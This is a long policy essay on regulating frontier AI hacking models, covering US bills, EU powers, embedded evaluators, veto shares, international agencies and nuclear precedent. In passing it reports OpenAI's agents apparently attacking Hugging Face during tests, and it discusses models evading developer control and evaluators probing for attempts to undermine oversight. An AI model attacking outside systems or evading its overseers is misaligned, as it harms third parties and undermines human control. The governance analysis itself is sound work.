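| Part | What the regulator receives | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Notice that a company has a model above a set size or hacking ability | Registration, which brings the other rules into force |
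| Security of the weights | The security plan, a list of everyone who holds a copy, and the results of practice break-ins | Repairs, fewer copies, or a halt to training |
| Testing | The model, with and without safeguards, before wide internal use and again before release | More tests or a delay |
| Power to block | The test results and the company's reply | No release, release to vetted users only, or withdrawal |
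| Incident reports | An account of each theft, escape or serious misuse, by a deadline | An investigation and changes |
| Audits | An outside firm's findings on whether the company keeps to its safety plan | Corrections and fines |
| Liability | Nothing in advance, because the victims bring the claims | Nothing, though a court can award compensation |

Most American proposals use size to decide which models or companies to regulate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's June proposal lowers the threshold to 10²⁵, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, as Quartz (2026) reported. Officials can check these numbers without running the model, but size is a poor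 guide to hacking ability because models of the same size can differ greatly in it.

A trigger based on ability, such as finishing AISI's 32-step break-in, would match the danger better than one based on size, but someone has to test the model first. The law could use size to decide which models must take a hacking test, and the result to decide which other rules apply, though a small model with unusual skill would still go untested.

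In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five levels of security for model weights. A lab at the highest level could hold off most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but the researchers thought it would take years to get there. Requiring that level immediately would shut every leading lab, while requiring much less would mean certifying companies whose weights a foreign intelligence service could still steal. Inspectors would also need access to the cloud companies that host the models.

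Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a law that required tests only before release would have missed that period. A regulator cannot test every version, since a model changes constantly during training, but it could require a test before more than a small team gets access. AISI found that models got further when testers used more computing power on each attempt, so an agency with a small budget might still underestimate what a rich attacker could do.

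A licensing system, which the United States uses for nuclear reactors, requires a company to wait for permission, whereas a power of suspension lets it go ahead until someone stops it. An overworked licensing agency holds up every model, including those defenders are waiting for, while an overworked agency that can only suspend lets dangerous ones through. Either agency should be able to allow a model for vetted users only. The Commerce Department's letter in June made no such exception. The decision on an open-weight model has to come before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

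Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed deadlines for incident reports in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labs would have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The law should also require labs to keep detailed logs and have someone read them.

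The definition of an incident can leave out the worst cases. Under California's law, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign spy service copied Mythos and used it quietly, it would cause neither, so the theft would not have to be reported under that definition.

The House draft would also require an audit every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would get full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could cost a lab up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted less than six months, so a company could gain and lose the world's most capable hacking model between two audits. The auditors would also check the company against its own safety plan, so a lab with a weak plan could still pass.

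Liability works best when everyone knows who caused the harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents that hack them, which would suit a case like Hugging Face. A hospital that criminals shut down would have more trouble, because it would have to show which model had found the flaw, and the developer could reply that the hospital had failed to install a patch. A small developer also could not pay for the damage from an attack on the scale of NotPetya.

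### What exists now

Few of these parts are in force anywhere, and only two of the measures below have any power to stop a release.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | No | No |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | No |
| Export-control letters | Yes | Yes, in effect, as in June |
| White House accord of 29 September | No | No |
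| Super Intelligence Force | No, it advises the president | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, New York's from 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because the companies let it. The June order was meant to make this access more regular. It gave officials until 1 August to design a framework under which a developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Under this timetable, the government would see a model like Mythos Preview before Apple or JPMorganChase did. But the order only encourages developers to take part, and it expressly rules out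 mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary this is. Anthropic had shown the government its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the Commerce Department still restricted it. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing system, though it is not called one. This system lacks the main advantage of formal licensing, which is that a company knows what it must do to get permission. Officials did not publish the framework for reviewing models. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, campaign groups wrote to demand its terms, and the non-profit Protect Democracy reportedly sued to obtain it.

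The legal basis is uncertain too. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June restriction an unprecedented use of export law. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework, whether or not the decision was wise.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. Its main measures are internal and external safety auditors, and WPXI reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Nobody can fine a company for leaving the accord. A company that left would risk the president's anger, which harmed Anthropic in 2026, but he could punish a careful company as easily as a reckless one.

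Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…* (2026) reported. The force has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter also proposes studying whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards.

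That duty would fill a gap, but the people studying it have interests of their own. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, one of which reportedly uses Mythos to break into foreign networks. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair. Trahan objects that the force has no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois share a core requirement with international rules that developers write, publish and follow a plan for the worst risks. Anthropic endorsed California's law partly because it would make what the company and several rivals already did a legal duty, with fines for breaking published commitments. The duty stops a company from quietly dropping its safety work but requires little that the leading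 labs were not already doing.

The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, require changes, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect the weights and report serious incidents. Unlike an American takeover of Anthropic, the law covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. But the EU cannot stop the NSA from using Mythos, and it is doubtful how far the law applies to a model that a Californian company uses only internally. A withdrawal order could also take a tool away from European defenders, who already had less access than Americans.

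### The bills before the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The table shows the main proposals.

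| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A system could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above set thresholds | A private draft |
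| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A new federal AI department | Before every release of an advanced system | Introduced in both houses in September |

The FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules from the June House draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the draft became a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model's development, release or internal use. The order could therefore cover a model that a company had kept secret from outsiders, if the secretary learned of it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that ignoring the order could bring civil or criminal penalties.

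"Imminent" is an awkward test for a hacking model. The danger usually comes from a future user nobody has identified, so officials who wait until an attack is imminent may act too late. But if they read the word loosely, they could suspend any strong model at any time.

The fight over this bill has mostly been about state laws. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. A group of House Democrats working on AI policy rejected it the same day because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner, which would make it harder to find the votes to override a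 veto.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied a shutdown order from Homeland Security could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Companies would also have to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. A shutdown would work on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not on a stolen copy.

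### Anthropic's thresholds and its judge

Anthropic began showing US lawmakers its own draft bill this autumn. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft does not list AI that speeds up AI development, which Anthropic's June proposal had named as a fourth danger.

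The House draft uses the same two numbers in its definition of catastrophic risk, so they are not unusually generous to Anthropic. They are still high for hacking. WannaCry cost England's health service £92 million, so a model that threatened to do the same to one country's hospitals would be well below the financial threshold. The government would then have to show that more than 50 patients were likely to die or suffer serious injury. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the labs have disclosed has caused damage or deaths on this scale. The government may still have been able to act, since the threshold concerns what a model might do next, but officials would have to rely heavily on prediction.

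The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in procedure. Outside evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, which would give Anthropic the independent hearing it did not have in June. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other agency could halt the model's development, release or internal use, so the Pentagon and Homeland Security could not act alone.

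The Commerce Department also could not suspend a model for a few days while it waited for the judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The proposal to pause and ban

Senator Sanders, who also wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

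The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and whether that covers hacking models depends on how it defines the word. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across many kinds of task, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which Mythos-class models already have. The bill would ban these models if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might not apply to them yet if a system had to meet several. Caleb Max, who heads a group that favours business-friendly AI laws, told TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* that some executives might say they had already crossed the line, which would make the bill a de facto ban on AI.

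The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers can train a model to refuse to carry out such attacks, but removing the underlying skill would probably also remove much of the model's value for defence.

### Can a regulator do the job?

Regulation's main advantage over nationalisation is that the overseer does not own the company. A regulator that blocks a model loses no money, and a company that thinks the regulator is wrong can sue, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A state laboratory would have little chance of suing the department that owned it, and its managers might not want to.

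Critics doubt that a public agency can understand these models well enough. The House draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which is about what Anthropic committed in model credits to Project Glasswing alone. But a regulator has to test models, which is much cheaper than building them, and CAISI and AISI have already produced some of the best public evidence on what these models can do. CAISI's weak legal position is a more serious problem. It grew out of an institute that the Biden administration set up by executive order, so a president could close or ignore it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the House draft would give CAISI a basis in law.

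Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it should control. The companies already have an advantage because they are helping to write the rules. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on a bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar before the public could read it. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.

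Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules, while a rival group planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Trump has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A critic worried about regulatory capture would answer that these leaders expect their companies to survive the regulation because they are writing it.

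These divisions within the industry offer some protection against capture, since a rule that suits Anthropic may not suit its rivals. Anthropic's draft lets labs pay their own evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. Protection would be stronger if the regulator chose each lab's evaluator and paid for the work from a levy on all the labs. Nationalisation would not eliminate capture either, because the department that ran a state laboratory would be judging its own work and would want good results as much as any company does.

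The objection with the most evidence behind it is that legislation is too slow. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills to get them through the committees, and by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft's main safety rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold over those three years. A law can keep up with that growth only if it fixes the agency's powers and lets the agency update the tests. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, however, Congress would have to approve any new definition of the models covered.

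Unreleased models are the hardest to regulate. Rules that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or Anthropic's accidents, because these happened during tests. A regulator could learn about unreleased models from registration, from staff with legal protection for reporting dangers, or from evaluators who work inside the company. A company might still hide a model for a while, but it would risk criminal charges, whereas now it risks little more than bad publicity. These rules would not cover the government's own hacking unless the law also gave the regulator authority over the NSA's use of models.

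### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents argue that rules slow American labs while Chinese labs carry on, so the United States could face an enemy with better hacking models. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three assumptions: that speed brings a lasting lead, that safety rules greatly slow innovation, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules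 reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, pointing to environmental standards for cars. He disputes the third by warning that powerful AI without safeguards also gives a country's enemies better weapons.

His first point holds up well for hacking, where AISI put open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones before this spring's jump in ability. But a 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. The comparison with cars is weaker, because delaying a carmaker by a month does not give a foreign spy service a month's advantage. Whether Abiri's third point holds depends on the rule. Requirements to guard the weights help the United States in a race, since a thief could wipe out the whole lead in a day.

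A review before release also does less harm than the calculation suggests. It delays the sale of a model, but the company can keep training the next one, and the government's own hackers and defenders can use the model in the meantime. American businesses would wait up to a month longer for better tools, which is a real harm if criminals already have good ones. China also restrains its labs with rules of its own, including the registration of models.

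A pause on development is different because it would stop the training itself. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but by their summary, the American pause would not depend on China's agreement. If the new department took a year to set up, as the airport-screening agency did, Chinese labs could close a 4-to-7-month American lead before American companies were allowed to resume.

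## Arrangements between ownership and regulation

Several designs fall between regulating a company from outside and taking it over entirely. They divide the five rights among different bodies, so that one can inspect a model, another can veto its release and a third holds a copy. Only the first of the five designs in the table was in use at Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026.

| Design | Members | What it can see | What it can stop | Who pays |
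|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Outside organisations that the company chooses | Much of the company's safety work, but not customer data | Nothing | The company or the evaluators' own funders |
| Special state share | A minister or a public trustee | Whatever the company's articles entitle the holder to see | The acts listed in the articles, such as a release | Almost free to hold, but shareholders may want compensation |
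| Allied programme | The United States, allied states and companies | Everything in the joint laboratory | Its own training runs and releases | Member states and companies |
| Public model | A government laboratory | Its own model | Only its own model | Taxpayers |
| International agency | States, perhaps including China | Company reports and data-centre use, later inspections | Nothing directly, though members could withhold chips | Probably member states |

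Suppose an American company wants to give a Mythos-class model to 300 hospitals in Germany, Brazil and Kenya, so they can find weaknesses in their own networks. The hospitals need the help because criminals often attack them. But some guard their passwords badly, and a thief with a hospital's login could use the model to attack someone else. An American intelligence agency might also prefer some foreign networks to stay weak. Each arrangement in this section would handle this decision differently.

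### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outsiders roughly the access that employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

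Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Late tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model its staff are running.

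Anthropic gave METR this access in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

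OpenAI followed on 16 November with shorter and narrower projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo researchers will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

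Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

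OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but notes that the company presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### Does the company's money compromise its evaluators?

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab from inside while doing other significant business with it, a standard Accenture would probably not meet. The non-profits in talks with Anthropic would use their own money.

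An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. This dependence also weakens the comparison with banking, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot remove the supervisor.

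The talks over publication suggest how much bargaining power evaluators have. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later METR had terms that ruled out a veto. An established evaluator can evidently get good terms, at least when a company has made a public promise, but Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms that are new to it. A legal right of access would protect the newer firms too, and would probably make them more independent than changing who pays them would.

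In the hospital case, METR could check whether Anthropic's vetting and filters work as the company claims, and publish its view. But METR could not see customer data, so after the release it could not tell whether a thief was using a hospital's account. If METR thought the release was reckless, it could only object. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inside evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

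### A share that carries only a veto

When the British government privatised the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1987, it kept one special share. The share pays no dividend, but the company needs the government's consent for certain steps, such as selling its nuclear business. An AI company could issue the state a similar share, and its articles of association could require the state's consent before it releases a model above a set level of hacking ability or gives anyone else a copy of the weights.

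A government veto with no share of profits avoids the main problem with profit-sharing stakes, because the government loses no dividends when it blocks a release. Anthropic's independent trust is based on a similar idea, since its members could choose directors but have no financial stake in the company. With a government veto, however, the state would hold the power and could keep it after the management changed.

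A veto is of little use unless its holder knows what they are vetoing, so the holder would need a right to see test results. The inside evaluators could provide these by reporting to the holder as well as the company. Creating the share would also be difficult. Shareholders might vote for it in return for a large government contract. If Congress imposed it, shareholders could claim compensation for any fall in the value of their shares.

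For the hospitals, the company would propose the release and the holder would approve or refuse it. A minister might approve the German hospitals and refuse the Brazilian ones because of a trade dispute. An independent trustee with a fixed term, a deadline and a duty to give written reasons would be less likely to refuse on those grounds. Neither could make the company serve the Kenyan hospitals if the company thought they were not worth the trouble.

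### Four institutions that depend on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could reinforce one another. (The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.) All four rely on the vast number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, so governments can see who is buying large numbers of them and block sales to buyers that break the rules.

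| Institution | How it would work | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| National rules based on computing power | Companies report big training runs in advance, protect the weights and submit to data-centre audits; later they may need approval to train or release a model | A company trains a dangerous model in secret |
| International AI Agency | It sets common standards, checks companies and data centres, and helps countries share the benefits | Countries undercut each other's rules |
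| Secure Chips Agreement | Members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards | A country becomes a haven for unregulated training |
| Allied public-private programme | The United States, its allies and leading companies train models together | Rival projects race and neglect safety |

The allied programme would include countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Canada. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, which does open science with few military uses. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and technology while the United States stays in charge. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme has also become notorious for delays and overspending.

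The programme would start with a pilot in which members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster of computers in the United States and train a model on it. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Companies would share in the profits, which Belfield thinks is the best way to get their willing help. He considers nationalisation very unlikely because of its cost, the lawsuits and the US government's lack of recent experience.

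Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A national project comes first on security. Private companies come first on feasibility, where the allied project is last. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says experts on AI governance disagree on the matter. His best argument, on misuse, is that a president could not easily use a joint laboratory for a secret attack if allied officials worked there and knew what it was training.

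### Would the allies trust Washington?

Belfield considers giving each state one vote, weighting votes by contribution, or requiring everyone to agree. All three risk deadlock or a vote that the United States loses, so he expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could object or leave, which he calls "voice" and "exit".

Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave allies a reason for distrust, because it made no exception for citizens of the closest US intelligence partners. Belfield, writing in 2024, argues that allies have some bargaining power because the chip industry depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But he concedes that the East Asian allies rely on American military protection and would struggle to act alone. Leaving would also take years to have an effect, while Washington could cut off an ally's access in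 a day.

Under one of Belfield's options, users in every member country would reach the model through a central service, so Washington could cut off the German hospitals' access at any time. Under another, the programme would send the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, so Germany could keep serving its hospitals during a dispute with Washington. Guaranteeing access in this way could make the programme more trustworthy to allies, but every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Under either option, hospitals in Brazil and Kenya would have no claim to access unless their governments joined or the members chose to help them.

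The chip-based scheme is also less suited to controlling hacking capability than to controlling the biggest future models. Belfield warned that his plans would be less compelling if better methods let developers do more with less computing power. A chip agreement also could not recall copies of a downloadable model such as Kimi K3, though it might slow the training of its successor.

### An international agency

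Belfield's International AI Agency would grow out of the network of government testing institutes that includes AISI and CAISI. Those institutes would first share results and agree on how to test models. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, and later monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods that reveal how much a chip is working but not what it is computing. On-site inspections would come last. Belfield expects the agency to include American allies but not China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and the fear of spying. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China. Including China would cover more of the leading developers but make agreement much harder.

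The agency would be good at detecting large training runs but bad at detecting attacks, because any one user, whether a hospital or a criminal, needs little computing power to run a trained model. Enforcement of the chip agreement would also be slow, since a country that broke the rules would lose its next shipment but keep the chips it already had.

For the 300 hospitals, the agency could write a common standard for vetting users and check that the company applied it. Belfield would also give the agency a duty to spread the benefits of AI. Unlike American ministers or shareholders, it would then have a reason to argue for the Kenyan hospitals, though it could not order the company to serve them.

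### A public model and its safeguards

A government could also build its own model and leave the companies alone. In 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, though it is far less capable than the leading models. A public model strong enough for security work would make a country less dependent on companies' decisions about whom to serve. The state could offer it to the Kenyan hospitals as foreign aid, even if Anthropic refused to supply them. But a public model would give the state no power over a private release it considered dangerous. The state could also buy the hospitals access from a company, which would cost far less than training a model.

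A state laboratory needs its own restraints. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the most extreme case, in which the US government brings all work on human-level AI into one project. It proposes seven features to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against creating one.

| Feature | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports, an urgent line to the president and protection for dissenters | Leaders do not hear what technicians know |
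| Power to pause training at once, and formal approval before each new stage | Work continues because nobody has the authority to stop it |
| A board of technical experts with legal power over key decisions | Managers approve their own risks |
| Separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks | The people managing a risk understate it |
| An intelligence and crisis-planning office outside the project | Builders exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste |
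| Research on ways to verify international agreements | Governments want to slow down but cannot check on each other |
| Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research | Models work faster than people can supervise them |

The president would appoint the board's civilian members with the Senate's approval, a process Hastings-Woodhouse takes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board can only make recommendations, but she would have Congress give hers the power to refuse. Before each stage, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project, the technical team would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. Without such evidence, the work would stop. She accepts that current science may make long pauses necessary.

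The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, which would keep a few experts from running foreign policy. But its main powers concern training and internal use, while a release to foreign hospitals is partly a diplomatic decision. In the hospital case, the executive branch could therefore send the model to Kenya, or withhold it to protect a spying operation there, without the board's consent. The seven features also include no rule on reporting the software flaws that a model finds. A law for a state hacking laboratory would have to cover both foreign releases and the reporting of flaws.

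### Divided authority in an emergency

Dividing power among several bodies can slow decisions. If a release needed the consent of five bodies and each independently approved 90 percent of sound requests, all five would approve only 59 percent of them (0.9⁵). Hospitals might wait months for a release while criminals attacked them.

Hastings-Woodhouse avoids this problem for shutdowns by making it much easier to stop than to restart. Any technician could halt a training run through one designated colleague, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. The technician might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. The board would make the final decision. Sabotage and false alarms would still be possible, but a mistaken halt of an hour would do little harm. For warnings, she borrows from a US system for urgent intelligence.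 In its first year, that system cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Her rules help less when the emergency requires wider access. If attackers were exploiting a new flaw in hospital software, hospitals might need the model that afternoon, and a board that required a large majority would delay access. The bodies could agree in advance that one named official may give vetted hospitals access for two weeks, and that any extension requires a review. The hospitals would have to be vetted before the emergency, since nobody could check 300 of them in an afternoon.

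## The nuclear precedent

Since 1942 the United States has owned, licensed, insured and inspected nuclear technology, so people who want to nationalise AI companies, regulate them or leave them alone can all cite parts of that history. The history supports regulation better than nationalisation, because the government built the atomic bomb itself and never had to take it from a private company.

### Physicists, the Army and a state monopoly

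Scientists began restricting nuclear knowledge before the government did. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to hold back results that could help Nazi Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French researcher. The US government's uranium committee was not interested in controls, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. From June, a committee of scientists reviewed papers on nuclear fission before journals published them.

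Withholding nuclear research from publication may have mattered a good deal. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. But another American group published a clue to plutonium, and the British embassy protested. A Soviet expert noticed that American journals had stopped publishing nuclear research and concluded that the subject had become secret. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview had similar weaknesses, because rivals did not have to do the same and could learn from the announcement what was possible.

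The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in June 1942. Its Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for it under contract. By the end of the war, the government already owned nearly everything needed to make the bomb.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved this property from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC became the sole owner of all fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Previous owners of such material were due just compensation. Uranium ore could remain privately owned, but its owners needed a licence to sell more than a trivial amount.

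Congress also made nuclear information secret by default. Facts about making weapons or producing fissionable material were "Restricted Data" until the AEC released them. The government interpreted this to include facts discovered by private researchers. A similar rule for information about software flaws would be disastrous, because maintainers must know about a flaw before they can repair it.

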